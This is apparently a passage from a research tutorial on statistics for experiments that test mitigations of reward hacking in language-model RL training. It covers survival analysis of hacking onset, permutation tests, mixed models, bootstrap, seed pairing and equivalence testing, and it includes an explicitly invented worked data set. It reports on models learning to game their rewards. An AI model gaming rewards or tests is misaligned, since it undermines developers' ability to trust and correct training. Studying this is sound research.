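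The log-rank test compares two survival curves. At each onset step, it calculates the number of onsets expected in each condition if onsets were distributed in proportion to the runs still clean. It then adds up the differences between observed and expected onsets over all onset steps. Censored runs count among the clean runs until they end.

The hazard is the probability that a run begins hacking at the next step, given that it has not yet begun. A hazard ratio compares this probability between two conditions. For example, suppose 90% of unmitigated runs hack within 400 steps and a mitigation cuts the hazard to a third at every step. The share of runs that have not hacked by step 400 rises from 10% to about 46% (the cube root of 0.10), so about 54% of the mitigated runs still hack.

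A single hazard ratio describes the effect well only if the ratio stays roughly constant during training. The ratio would change if, for example, a mitigation blocked hacking completely for 150 steps and then stopped working. In very small experiments, every unmitigated run may begin hacking before any mitigated run does. The standard estimate of the hazard ratio is then infinite, even if the runs began hacking only a few steps apart.

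The restricted mean onset time avoids both problems. It is the average of min(t_τ, L), where L is a fixed number of steps that all the runs could have completed, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to L. When every run lasts L steps, this gives the same number as assigning the last step to clean runs, but the researcher describes it as the average number of clean steps out of the first 400 rather than the average onset. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* reports such a mean over all runs, with a limit of 50,000 epochs, along with the number of successful runs and the average over them.

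A condition's restricted mean is L if all its runs stay clean. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026), which studies how long training takes to leave a region, points out that a ratio to this value is relative to the observation window, not to any observed time. It also warns against resampling very few seeds to get an interval. Three seeds can form only ten different resamples, so the paper treats its original 95% ranges as descriptions of the data rather than confidence intervals.

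### How much information the timing adds

Measuring when hacking begins adds the most information when every run hacks. Suppose each of two conditions has five runs, and all ten runs begin hacking at different steps. Fisher's test on whether each run hacked gives p = 1, because all five runs hacked in both conditions. An exact rank test instead compares the onset steps, whose ranks can be assigned to the conditions in 252 ways. If every mitigated run begins hacking later than every unmitigated one, this test gives p = 2/252, or 0.008.

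With five runs per condition, the result stays significant despite some overlap if the mitigated run starts hacking first in no more than two of the 25 pairs of one mitigated and one unmitigated run (p = 0.032 for two). With three runs per condition, even complete separation gives only p = 0.10, the same limit as for Fisher's test.

The rank test does not measure how long the delay is. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026), a study of neural networks in a physics simulation, compared two groups of five runs that separated completely, with p = 0.008. The paper notes that this p-value shows only that the groups did not overlap. Onsets one step apart would give the same value as onsets 200 steps apart, so researchers should report the delay too.

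When some runs never hack, the gain depends on the chance p that a run hacks before training ends. In the simplest case, the hazard λ is constant over T steps, so p = 1 − e^(−x), where x = λT = −ln(1 − p).

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, here the logarithm of the hazard. A run whose onset step is recorded if it hacks gives p units of information on average, because only an observed onset contributes. A verdict has variance p(1 − p), and its expected value changes by xe^(−x) for each unit of change in ln λ. The information in a verdict is the square of that change divided by the variance:

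x²e^(−2x) / [p(1 − p)] = x²e^(−x) / (1 − e^(−x)).

Dividing by p gives the share of the information that the verdict keeps:

x²e^(−x) / (1 − e^(−x))².

The table shows this share, and the number of verdicts that would match ten runs with recorded onsets.

| Chance that a run hacks | Information kept by the verdict | Verdicts equivalent to ten runs with onsets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.6% | 10.0 |
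| 50% | 96% | 10.4 |
| 90% | 65% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 22% | 46 |

When half of the runs or fewer hack, recording the onset step adds little power, because most of the information about the hazard comes from how many runs stayed clean. When nearly all runs hack, the verdicts barely vary, but the researcher can still use the onset steps to tell a high hazard from a very high one.

The formula assumes a constant hazard, but real onsets may cluster more tightly. A hack usually takes some time to spread, so hacking is unlikely to take over in the first few steps and may take over at around the same time in most runs. Onset times would then provide much more information about a delay. By our calculation, if onsets had a standard deviation of 30 steps between runs, a t-test with five runs per condition would detect a 70-step delay about 90% of the time.

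For the log-rank test, the number of runs matters less than the number of onsets. With equal numbers of runs in the two conditions, the usual approximation for 80% power at the 5% level is

D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln θ)²,

where D is the total number of onsets and θ is the hazard ratio. Detecting a threefold ratio takes about 26 onsets. If 90% of unmitigated runs and 54% of mitigated runs hack, a run produces 0.72 onsets on average, so the experiment needs about 18 runs per condition. A comparison of verdicts would need about 23 by the corresponding approximation.

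Ten runs per condition can produce at most 20 onsets, enough to detect a hazard ratio of about 3.5. Five per condition can produce at most ten, enough to detect a ratio of about six. These approximations are rough for so few runs, but they show that measuring when hacking begins doesn't make a small experiment sensitive to modest effects. Comparing only whether runs reach an outcome also takes many runs. *Memory or a Clock?* estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in the share of agents that learn a task would take 93 seeds, and a five-point difference 369.

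### Estimating an onset from five runs

Deng and colleagues' data show how unreliable it is to estimate a typical onset from only a few runs. They built SimHack, a simulator that predicts when hacking will become dominant under an untried recipe. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model answers correctly, hacks or does something else. It learns from a few reference runs how the responses at one step change those probabilities at the next.

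To test the simulator, they trained Qwen3-4B with ten seeds for each of eight recipes, which differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. They split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average. The error was zero for the recipe with the lower learning rate. For the other seven, the error ranged from 8.8% for the recipe that began with the easiest problems to 44.5% for the one that left the most hackable problems until last.

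Part of that error comes from the target group, whose median is also based on only five runs. If both groups contribute equally, a five-run median typically differs from the recipe's true median by about 17%. But the average includes the recipe that probably never hacked, and excluding it raises the error between the two groups to 27%.

This gives a rough idea of how large a delay an experiment could detect. If onsets followed a bell curve, a 27% difference between two five-run medians would imply a standard deviation across single runs of about 44% of the typical onset. An experiment with five runs per condition could then reliably detect a shift of about 80% of the typical onset, by the approximation from the first section, for example from step 100 to step 180. Ten runs per condition could detect a shift of about 55%. For the recipe that began with the easiest problems, five runs could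 detect a shift of about 26%.

Five runs are also too few to rank recipes reliably. The correlation between the two groups' rankings of the eight recipes was 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. SimHack did better than five real runs, with a median error of 11.3% and a rank correlation of 0.85. The researchers had fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, which took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model.

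A simulator like this could help researchers choose which recipes to test and estimate how much onsets will vary. Deng and colleagues showed that SimHack can generalise to a different model size, problem order, learning rate or number of responses. Researchers would still need to test new mitigations, because a penalty or filter changes how training reacts to a hack, and the simulator would have to learn that change from runs that include the mitigation.

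### Delay or prevention

Wong and colleagues found that hacking began about 70 steps later on average with easier problems than with the standard ones (p < 0.001). They saw the same pattern in runs without a mitigation and in runs that penalised suspected hacks. Without a mitigation, all ten runs hacked in one set and six of ten in the other, so the meaning of the 70-step difference depends on how the average counted runs that never hacked.

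Suppose first that the four clean runs on the easier problems were counted as beginning to hack at step 400. If the six hacked runs began at step m on average, the average over all ten would be 0.6m + 160. If that is only 70 steps later than the average on the standard problems, the six runs must have begun earlier on average than the runs on the standard problems, unless the standard runs began after step 225 on average. It would be odd for easier problems to make hacking begin earlier.

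A comparison of only the runs that hacked is more plausible, and it understates the benefit. If hacking began at step 100 on average with the standard problems, and at step 170 on average in the six runs that hacked with the easier problems, the restricted means over 400 steps would be 100 and 262. The easier problems would have added an average of 162 clean steps per run, rather than 70.

Wong and colleagues' rule sets a higher threshold on easier problems, but this probably explains only a small part of the delay. If hacking spreads as quickly as it did in the "silver" experiment, waiting for a higher fraction would add only about ten steps.

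Easier problems may have prevented hacking in the clean runs or only delayed it beyond step 400, and a restricted mean can't distinguish the two. Suppose that every unmitigated run begins hacking at step 100. If one mitigation delays all runs to step 220 and another keeps 40% of runs clean while the rest still begin at step 100, both have a restricted mean of 220 over 400 steps. But their survival curves differ. The first stays at 1 until step 220 and then falls to 0, while the second falls to 0.4 at step 100 and stays there.

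Longer training directly tests whether the easier problems did more than slow hacking down. When Wong and colleagues extended the runs on these problems to 800 steps, neither hacking nor the share of problems solved changed significantly. Six of the ten runs had hacked in the first 400 steps. If the risk of hacking had stayed constant, each of the four clean runs would have had about a 40% chance of staying clean for another 400 steps, and all four would have done so less than 3% of the time. The risk therefore seems to have fallen during training, which supports the researchers' view that the easier problems did more than slow hacking down.

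Part of that fall may come from the learning rate. Wong and colleagues' runs follow a cosine schedule, which gradually shrinks the updates. If the schedule ends at zero, the learning rate at step 300 of a 400-step run is only about 15% of its peak, so a run that is still clean by then has little opportunity to change. Extending the runs is a strong test of prevention only if the learning rate stays high enough for hacking to spread. With only four clean runs, even finding no onsets between steps 400 and 800 is compatible with a chance of up to 53% that such a run would begin hacking in that interval (a one-sided 95% limit).

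Delaying hacking can be enough if the developer plans to stop training early. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four problem orders predicted to delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four comparison orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. Deng and colleagues also predict the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have begun hacking. This is a better guide to when to stop than the median, by which half of the runs have begun.

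In one of Deng and colleagues' comparison orders, the easiest problems came first, and hacking started earlier than in many of the alternatives. Wong and colleagues' result is compatible with this because they replaced hard problems with easier ones, whereas this order only moved the hard problems to the end. Honest solutions to hard problems are rare, so a hack competes with fewer of them.

If a mitigation operates for only part of training, the researcher should also measure what happens after it ends. Beigi and colleagues switched a model to a reward based on the complete tests at about step 180, when 40% of its responses were hacks. Hacking fell to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the original reward, and hacking rose above 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. If they had stopped measuring when hacking was at 3%, they would have missed how quickly the model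 could return to it.

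## Testing a mitigation with few runs, worked on one data set

A researcher who switches from verdicts to hack fractions or onset steps usually changes the statistical test too, so it can be hard to tell which change lowered the p-value. Applying several tests to one small data set helps separate the two effects.

We invented the data below and did the calculations ourselves. There are six control runs and six runs with a mitigation, each lasting 400 steps. We measure each run's final hack fraction on 500 test episodes and define its onset as the first step at which half of the training episodes are hacks.

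| Condition | Final hack fractions | Onset steps |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.61, 0.04 | 85, 95, 110, 130, 170, one run never |
| Mitigation | 0.58, 0.31, 0.22, 0.09, 0.03, 0.01 | 240, five runs never |

The hack fraction averages 0.613 in the control condition and 0.207 with the mitigation.

### Verdicts

Five of the six control runs and one of the six mitigated runs ended with a hack fraction of at least 50%, the threshold used here for counting a run as hacked. If the mitigation has no effect, all 924 ways of dividing the twelve runs into two groups of six are equally likely. A permutation test counts how many of these divisions separate the groups at least as strongly as the actual division does.

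Fisher's exact test is the permutation test applied to verdicts. Of the 924 divisions, 36 put exactly five of the six hacked runs in the control group and one puts all six there. Another 37 are just as lopsided in the other direction, so p = 74/924, or 0.080. Boschloo's test gives 0.039 for the same counts.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 60%, five control runs and no mitigated runs count as hacking, and the p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.015. At 20%, the counts are five and three, and the p-value is 0.55.

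### Hack fractions

A rank test uses the order of the hack fractions and needs no threshold. The Mann–Whitney version compares every mitigated run with every control run (36 pairs here) and counts the pairs in which the mitigated run hacked more. This count, called U, is 4 because four mitigated runs hacked more than the control run that ended at 0.04, and none hacked more than any of the other control runs.

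Without ties, the numbers of divisions that give U = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, a total of 12. Doubling that total to include the opposite direction gives p = 24/924, or 0.026.

The rank test does not use the size of the differences, so it would give the same result if the mitigated run at 0.58 had ended at 0.40. A permutation test on the averages does use their size. Only 14 of the 924 divisions give the mitigated group an average of 0.207 or less. One of them contains the six lowest fractions, and the other 13 replace one of those six with a higher one. The two-sided p-value is 28/924, or 0.030.

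Welch's t-test also compares averages, but it relies on a formula instead of counting divisions:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where x̄ is a condition's average, s its standard deviation between runs and n its number of runs. The standard deviations are 0.290 for the control runs and 0.216 for the mitigated ones. The standard error is therefore 0.148, and t = 0.407/0.148 = 2.75.

The test compares t with a distribution whose width depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how precisely the data determine the standard error. Welch's formula, included in the tutorial by Colas and colleagues, gives 9.2 degrees of freedom here, so p is about 0.022. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.07 to 0.74. The mitigation probably helps, but it could be preventing anywhere from a small part of the hacking to most of it.

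Without the control run at 0.04, t would be 5.5 instead of 2.75. The run belongs in the comparison even though it looks like an outlier, because the control recipe sometimes produces clean runs.

Welch's test assumes that averages of six runs roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when each run either hacks or doesn't. When Colas and colleagues compared groups of runs from a single algorithm, the test's false positive rate with five runs per group was slightly above 5%. They suspected that the scores had two peaks, and they recommend a stricter significance level. Permutation tests don't assume a bell curve, but they test whether the mitigation has any effect, so a mitigation that made runs more variable without changing their average could also affect the result.

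### Onset steps

Six runs never reached onset, so the analysis has to allow for censoring. The log-rank test compares the number of onsets in the control group with the expected number, which is the sum, over all onset steps, of the control group's share of the runs still clean.

| Onset step | Clean control runs just before | Clean mitigated runs just before | Expected control onsets |
|---|---|---|---|
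| 85 | 6 | 6 | 0.500 |
| 95 | 5 | 6 | 0.455 |
| 110 | 4 | 6 | 0.400 |
| 130 | 3 | 6 | 0.333 |
| 170 | 2 | 6 | 0.250 |
| 240 | 1 | 6 | 0.143 |

The control group had five onsets, 2.92 more than the expected total of 2.08. Seven of the 924 divisions give an excess at least that large. One puts all six onsets in the control group, and the other six put the five earliest onsets there along with one of the six runs that stayed clean. Doubling that count gives p = 14/924, or 0.015. The usual large-sample formula gives 0.010, which is somewhat too small for twelve runs.

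The restricted means show the size of the effect more clearly. The mitigated runs averaged 373 clean steps out of 400, and the control runs averaged 165. A permutation test on the 208-step difference also gives a p-value of 0.015, because the same 14 divisions of the runs are the most extreme.

### Separating the measure from the test

| Outcome | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at 50% | Fisher | 0.080 |
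| Verdict at 50% | Boschloo | 0.039 |
| Verdict at 50% | t-test on zeros and ones | 0.018 |
| Hack fraction | Permutation test on averages | 0.030 |
| Hack fraction | Rank test | 0.026 |
| Hack fraction | Welch's t-test | 0.022 |
| Onset step | Permutation log-rank | 0.015 |

When both measures are compared with t-tests, the hack fraction has no advantage over the verdicts. Welch's t-test on the hack fractions gives p = 0.022, and a t-test on the verdicts, with each hacked run scored as 1 and each clean run as 0, gives p = 0.018. A paper that reported only Welch's 0.022 for the hack fractions and Fisher's 0.080 for the verdicts would seem to show that the finer measure made the experiment more sensitive, when the difference came from the choice of test.

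A t-test on zeros and ones is fairly safe with these numbers of runs, although it looks improper. If complete separation (where t is undefined) is treated as significant, Welch's test is significant at the 5% level for exactly the same counts of verdicts as Boschloo's test, and its false positive rate is at most 3.9%.

Among the permutation tests alone, the p-value falls from 0.080 for verdicts to 0.030 for average hack fractions and 0.015 for onset steps. Much of that fall comes from breaking ties. Fisher's test treats the 36 divisions with five hacked runs in the control group as equally extreme and includes all of them in the p-value. The hack fractions and onset steps distinguish between those divisions, so fewer of them are included. Using the mid-p-value would also lower Fisher's 0.080 to 0.041.

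A fair comparison of measures therefore uses the same type of test for each one. It also needs more than one data set, because a lower p-value in a single experiment doesn't show that a measure has more power.

Two tests of the same measure can disagree on real data. Jiang and colleagues published the outcome of each run, ten without a penalty and ten with it. They classified seven of the unpenalised runs and two of the penalised ones as hacking, which gives p = 0.070 under Fisher's test. They also recorded a finer measure, the gap between the share of solutions that passed the visible tests and the share that passed all the tests. This gap averaged 0.67 without the penalty and 0.22 with it. Welch's test on the gaps gives p = 0.013 by our calculation, but a rank test gives about 0.09.

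The rank test gives weaker evidence because three unpenalised runs had gaps of 0.083 or less, while most penalised runs had gaps between 0.08 and 0.33. It uses only the order of the gaps, so when compared with a gap of zero, a gap of 0.10 counts as much as a gap of 0.95. The t-test gives little weight to these small differences and much more to the seven unpenalised runs with gaps near 0.9. It is better suited to a claim about the average amount of hacking. However, two of the three unpenalised runs with small gaps had collapsed and solved nothing, so their zeros should not count as honest behaviour in either test.

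With three runs per condition, permutation tests on hack fractions, reward shares and onset steps all have the same minimum p-value as Fisher's test, 0.10. A t-test can give a lower p-value. If three control runs ended at 0.82, 0.78 and 0.74 and three mitigated runs at 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01, Welch's test would give p < 0.0001.

That number depends on the assumption that three similar runs show how much the recipe varies. In the six-run data, one control run stayed clean. If the recipe produces a clean run one time in six, there is a 58% chance that all three runs of a smaller experiment would hack, and the researcher would then have no evidence that the recipe can produce a clean run.

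### Mixed-effects models

Pooling the episodes gives an implausibly strong result, and the test is invalid because it ignores the design effect. The control runs produced 1,840 hacks in 3,000 test episodes, and the mitigated runs produced 620 in another 3,000. A test that treats all 6,000 episodes as independent has a standard error of 0.0116, so z is about 35 and the p-value has more than 200 zeros after the decimal point. The standard error based on runs is 13 times larger.

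A mixed-effects logistic model uses individual episodes but allows for differences between runs:

log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = β₀ + β₁x_i + u_i.

Here p_i is the probability that an episode of run i is a hack, x_i is 1 for mitigated runs and 0 for control runs, and β₁ is the effect of the mitigation in log-odds. Again, u_i is the run's own deviation, which is assumed to follow a normal distribution with variance σ_u².

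The weak point is the estimate of σ_u², because only twelve runs provide information about it, however many episodes there are. Maximum likelihood, a common way to fit such models, tends to underestimate σ_u² when runs are few. The software may then compare the test statistic with a normal distribution, as if σ_u² were known.

In the worked data, with 500 episodes per run, the model gives nearly the same result as comparing the twelve observed log-odds. The averages of the two groups differ by 2.34. By our approximation, maximum likelihood underestimates σ_u² by about a sixth and gives a p-value of about 0.013. Correcting the variance and using a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom raises the p-value to 0.046.

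Medical statisticians have tested these models on trials that randomise whole clinics or families. In *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (2016), Kahan, Forbes and colleagues simulated trials of a treatment with no effect. With six groups in total, uncorrected mixed models gave false positives in 8.4% to 8.6% of trials. A correction to the degrees of freedom kept the rate below 5.2%, as did a simple comparison of group averages.

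Kahan and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of blood transfusion policies with 936 patients in six hospitals, three per policy. Every method estimated the same reduction of 0.7 units of blood per patient. The p-value was below 0.001 when the analysis ignored hospitals, 0.01 with an uncorrected mixed model, 0.04 with the correction, and 0.12 in a comparison of hospital averages. The intraclass correlation was about 0.01, and we would expect a much higher one when each training run either hacks or stays clean.

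Yes-or-no outcomes such as hack labels add further difficulties. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, simulated trials with 8 to 30 groups and found that a common method of fitting the logistic model sometimes underestimated the standard error. A different fitting method, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus two, usually controlled false positives.

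But a t-test on the groups' log-odds did so more consistently. When all groups were the same size, it also had about two percentage points more power on average. The mixed model did better when group sizes varied widely, but researchers can give every training run the same number of test episodes, so they would usually gain little from the more complicated model.

Thompson and colleagues also found that lopsided or flat distributions of group effects made little difference. But their intraclass correlations went up to only 0.1, and they did not simulate groups that split into two separate clusters, as hacked and clean runs often do. A log-odds scale also exaggerates some differences that hardly matter. The gap between final hack fractions of 0.01 and 0.04 is 1.4 on this scale, the same as the gap between 0.50 and 0.80. If the claim is about the average hack fraction, a test on the fractions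 themselves is easier to interpret.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

Cluster-robust standard errors avoid assumptions about the shape of u_i. The researcher fits an ordinary regression to the episodes, adds up the residuals within each run, and estimates the variance from the squares of those totals. Residuals in the same run can be correlated in any way, as long as different runs are independent. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that the method is guaranteed to be valid only in the limit of many clusters, which here are runs.

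With few runs, the variance estimate is too low on average because each condition's average lies closer to its own runs than the true mean does. With six runs per condition and equal numbers of episodes, the raw formula averages only five-sixths of the true variance. Software commonly multiplies the estimate by G/(G − 1), where G is the total number of runs, which raises it to only 91% of the true variance. In the worked data, the test with this correction gives t = 2.89 with 11 degrees of freedom and p = 0.015, compared with p = 0.022 from Welch's test on the run averages.

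Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, derive the size of this bias. For a comparison of treated and untreated clusters, the relative bias shrinks in proportion to the larger of 1/G₁ and 1/G₀, where G₁ and G₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated clusters. Adding 50 control runs therefore does little to reduce the bias in an experiment with three mitigated runs.

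Their correction makes the bias shrink with the square of the number of clusters instead. In simulations, it performed about as well as the wild cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly flips the signs of whole clusters' residuals at random. But Pesaran and Xie warn that their corrected variance estimate can be negative with two or four treated clusters, and the wild bootstrap also becomes unreliable when very few clusters are treated.

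Uncorrected cluster-robust errors can give more false positives than uncorrected mixed models. Kahan and colleagues also tested generalised estimating equations, a regression method for correlated data that commonly uses these errors. With six groups, the method gave false positives 18.5% of the time. In the transfusion trial, a small-sample correction raised the method's p-value from 0.01 to 0.15.

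### The hierarchical bootstrap

The hierarchical bootstrap simulates repeating the whole experiment. It draws six control runs at random from the six available, allowing repeats, and does the same for the mitigated runs. It then draws 500 episodes from each selected run, again allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two conditions. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval.

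Resampling runs is right, but with only six runs per condition the bootstrap interval is too narrow. The average of n resampled values has only (n − 1)/n of the variance it should have, and the method ignores the uncertainty in estimating the spread from six runs. Together, these make the interval about 80% as wide as a t-interval with six runs per condition and about 58% as wide with three. In the worked data, the bootstrap interval is roughly 0.14 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.74 for Welch's t-interval.

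Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured how often such intervals contain the true difference. They simulated models that distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and resampled both training runs and test images. When differences between runs dominated, the nominal 95% interval contained the true difference 84% of the time with two runs per method and 94–95% of the time with five to eight. When the runs' scores on the same images were more strongly correlated, coverage was 73% with two runs and only 90% with five.

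Resampling only the test images, which ignores the differences between runs, was far worse, with coverage near 53% however many runs there were.

For two or three runs per method, Knopov and Shvai recommend a Welch interval on the run averages instead of the bootstrap. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. None of these methods can recover an outcome that did not occur in the sample. If all six control runs had happened to hack, every resampled control group would have contained only hacked runs.

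### Pairing runs by seed

A researcher can pair each control run with a mitigated run that uses the same seed, then analyse the differences within pairs. If the seed makes both runs hack more or less, subtracting one from the other removes that shared variation. If the amount of hacking has standard deviation σ in both groups and correlation r within pairs, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r), compared with 2σ² for uncorrelated runs.

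The exact test for pairs is a sign-flip test. If the mitigation does nothing, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign, so the test compares the observed average with the averages from every possible combination of signs. *Memory or a Clock?* uses this test on 20 training seeds and treats the seed, not the test map, as the unit.

Pairing reduces the number of rearrangements, which raises the smallest p-value a test can give. Six pairs have 64 sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. It is 0.0625 with five pairs and 0.25 with three. Metoyer trained agents that could tamper with their reward, along with matched agents for which the same action did nothing. In one setting, across all four seeds, the agents used the action in 26% to 27% of steps when it worked and in at most 1.3% when it didn't. The smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give on four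 pairs is 0.125, whereas an unpaired rank test gives 0.029.

A real experiment with five blocks of runs, each block sharing a seed, had the same problem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models on random rewards, reports a 35.7-point difference in average gain between two conditions. Three of five seeds in one condition and none in the other had what the paper calls a jackpot. Both comparisons have p = 0.25. In another comparison, the researchers average the results from three checkpoints for each seed instead of counting them as 15 independent observations.

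A paired t-test is less restricted, but it has only n − 1 degrees of freedom, compared with 2(n − 1) for an unpaired test. We calculate that pairing narrows the confidence interval only if r exceeds about 0.14 with ten runs per condition, 0.25 with six and 0.58 with three.

Language model runs that share a seed may not be very similar. In Wong and colleagues' environments, two such runs use the problems in the same order, but once the mitigation changes an update, the two models write different responses and receive different rewards. An early accidental hack in one run might not occur in the other.

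Knopov and Shvai found both positive and negative correlations. Among small image classifiers that shared a seed, the correlations between paired settings were −0.23 and −0.44, though with ten pairs neither was distinguishable from zero. If those correlations were real, two comparisons would need 36 and 28 runs in matched pairs, but only 28 and 20 if unpaired. In language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, one comparison had a correlation of 0.48. Others ranged from −0.51 to 0.80, but each had only five pairs.

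The pairs have to come from the experimental design. The worked data list the runs in each condition from highest to lowest fraction. Pairing them in that order would give a paired t-test p-value of about 0.007, but that result would be meaningless because sorting the runs creates the correlation within pairs.

Runs can also share conditions other than the seed, such as the hardware or software version. If all control runs finish before a software update and all mitigated runs start after it, the update could cause the difference between the two groups. Krishnamachari recommends running both methods under each set of conditions and randomising their order.

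### How many episodes to evaluate per run

More test episodes make each run's hack fraction more precise but leave less compute for additional runs. Let C be the compute needed to train a run and c the compute needed to test one episode. An experiment with n runs and m test episodes per run uses n(C + mc) compute, and the average over its runs has variance (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/n, as before.

With a total budget B, the researcher can afford n = B/(C + mc) runs. Substituting this gives a variance of

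(C + mc) × (σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / B.

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. The term mcσ_b² grows with m, and the term Cσ_w²/m shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of episodes is

m* = √((C/c) × σ_w²/σ_b²) = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is the intraclass correlation. The total budget does not appear in the formula, so a larger budget should go entirely into more runs.

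In the worked data, σ_b² is about 0.065 and σ_w² about 0.146, which makes ρ about 0.31. If each run has 102,400 training episodes, as in the coding environment, and a test episode takes as much compute as a training episode, C/c is 102,400 and m* is about 480. Training also includes updating the model, so the true ratio is probably higher. If it were three times as high, m* would be about 830.

The exact number hardly matters. The table gives the variance for a fixed budget, compared with the variance at 480 episodes per run.

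| Test episodes per run | Increase in variance |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 480 | none |
| 5,000 | 4% |
| 102,400 | 98% |

Anything from 100 to 5,000 episodes is therefore reasonable. Testing 480 episodes costs about 0.5% as much as training the run, so skipping the tests would not save enough for another run in an experiment of this size. The best number of test episodes, m*, is lower when labelling is expensive. If a person reads each response and this makes a test episode 100 times as expensive, m* is about 48.

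The formula applies to the hack fraction. Repeated testing can help more with verdicts near a threshold, as *Memory or a Clock?* shows. When its researchers replayed the saved checkpoints of 30 agents, eight agents received a different verdict on whether they had learned the task. The researchers estimate that 76% of the variation in this verdict comes from the randomness of testing. Evaluating each run three times instead of once would cut the number of seeds needed to detect a ten-point difference from 93 to 46.

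Final success on the same task was much less noisy, and detecting a ten-point difference took only 11 seeds. For a five-point difference, two further evaluations per run reduced the number of seeds needed only from 43 to 36. A researcher can test a few saved models twice to find out whether further evaluations would greatly reduce the number of seeds needed.

### Showing that a mitigation leaves no extra hacking

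A developer may want to show that a mitigated model hacks no more than a model trained with the loophole closed. A non-significant result doesn't show this, because an experiment with few runs can easily miss a real difference.

Suppose six runs with the loophole closed all end with a measured hack fraction of about 0.02, caused by labelling errors. The six mitigated runs average 0.207, about ten times as much. Welch's test gives p = 0.088, so a researcher who treats a non-significant difference as no difference would conclude that the mitigation had removed all the extra hacking.

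In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests, one against a difference of +δ or more and one against −δ or less. Both reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. In the example, the 90% interval for extra hacking is 0.01 to 0.36, so the data do not establish equivalence at a margin of 0.05 or even 0.30.

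Knopov and Shvai work out how many runs such a claim needs. If the true difference is zero, the number per method for 80% power is approximately

n ≥ 2τ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²,

where τ is the standard deviation of the measured result between runs. Halving the margin again quadruples the number of runs. A claim that a mitigation leaves no extra hacking needs only the upper limit, since less hacking than expected would be welcome. The second number in the bracket is then 0.842 instead of 1.282. At a margin of 0.05, this one-sided version needs about five runs per condition if τ is 0.03, and about 50 if τ is 0.10.

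The comparison had two runs for each of two training methods. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. The methods differed by 0.0056, within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, well beyond that margin. In a simulation based on the variance of those runs, two runs per method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time, even if the methods were identical. Reaching 80% power would take 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, and about 42 if the true difference were as large as the observed one.

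Even the figure of 12 is very uncertain, because it is based on a variance estimated from two runs per method. The plausible range extends from four into the thousands. Knopov and Shvai suggest a pilot experiment with four to six runs per method, then new runs for the actual test. They tried this on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers. When they used the pilot's variance to choose the number of runs, power was only 60% to 66% instead of 80%, because most pilots underestimated the variance. Using an upper confidence limit for the variance raised power to 78–80% but required about one and a half times as many runs.

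An average difference near zero can also hide large effects in individual runs. *LocusRL* (2026) tests training interventions on agents that play Connect Four. In its first three seeds, adding one intervention to another lowered the win rate by 5.6 points, entirely because of one seed. Over seven further seeds, the average difference was −0.24 points, but the differences for individual seeds ranged from −17 to +17 points. *LocusRL* explicitly does not treat the small average as evidence of a negligible effect.

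Rare failures are the most serious problem for claims about reward hacking. Knopov and Shvai warn that if a small fraction of runs fail completely, a few runs per method will often contain no failure, and the test will then establish equivalence too often. Suppose a mitigation fails in one run out of ten and prevents hacking in the others. Five runs would all be clean 59% of the time. Their hack fractions would be close together and near the baseline, so they would be likely to pass an equivalence test.

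A developer concerned about such failures needs to bound the chance that a run hacks, as well as the average hack fraction. To rule out a chance of 20% or more with 95% confidence, the developer needs 14 runs, all without hacking. Ruling out 10% or more takes 29 such runs.

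## Whether the number measures the hacking that matters

A mitigation can lower the average hack fraction while making more runs hack. In a hypothetical experiment, five of ten control runs hack in 80% of episodes and the other five never hack, while all ten mitigated runs hack in 15% of episodes. The mean falls from 40% to 15%, but the share of runs that learned to hack rises from 50% to 100%.

The mean hack rate and the share of clean runs are both correct, but they support different claims. If a company trains many models and uses all of them, the mean predicts the total number of hacks. Ten models with 1,000 tasks each would produce about 4,000 hacks without the mitigation and 1,500 with it. A developer who tests every model and discards those that hack would do better without the mitigation, because half of the control runs are clean and none of the mitigated runs are.

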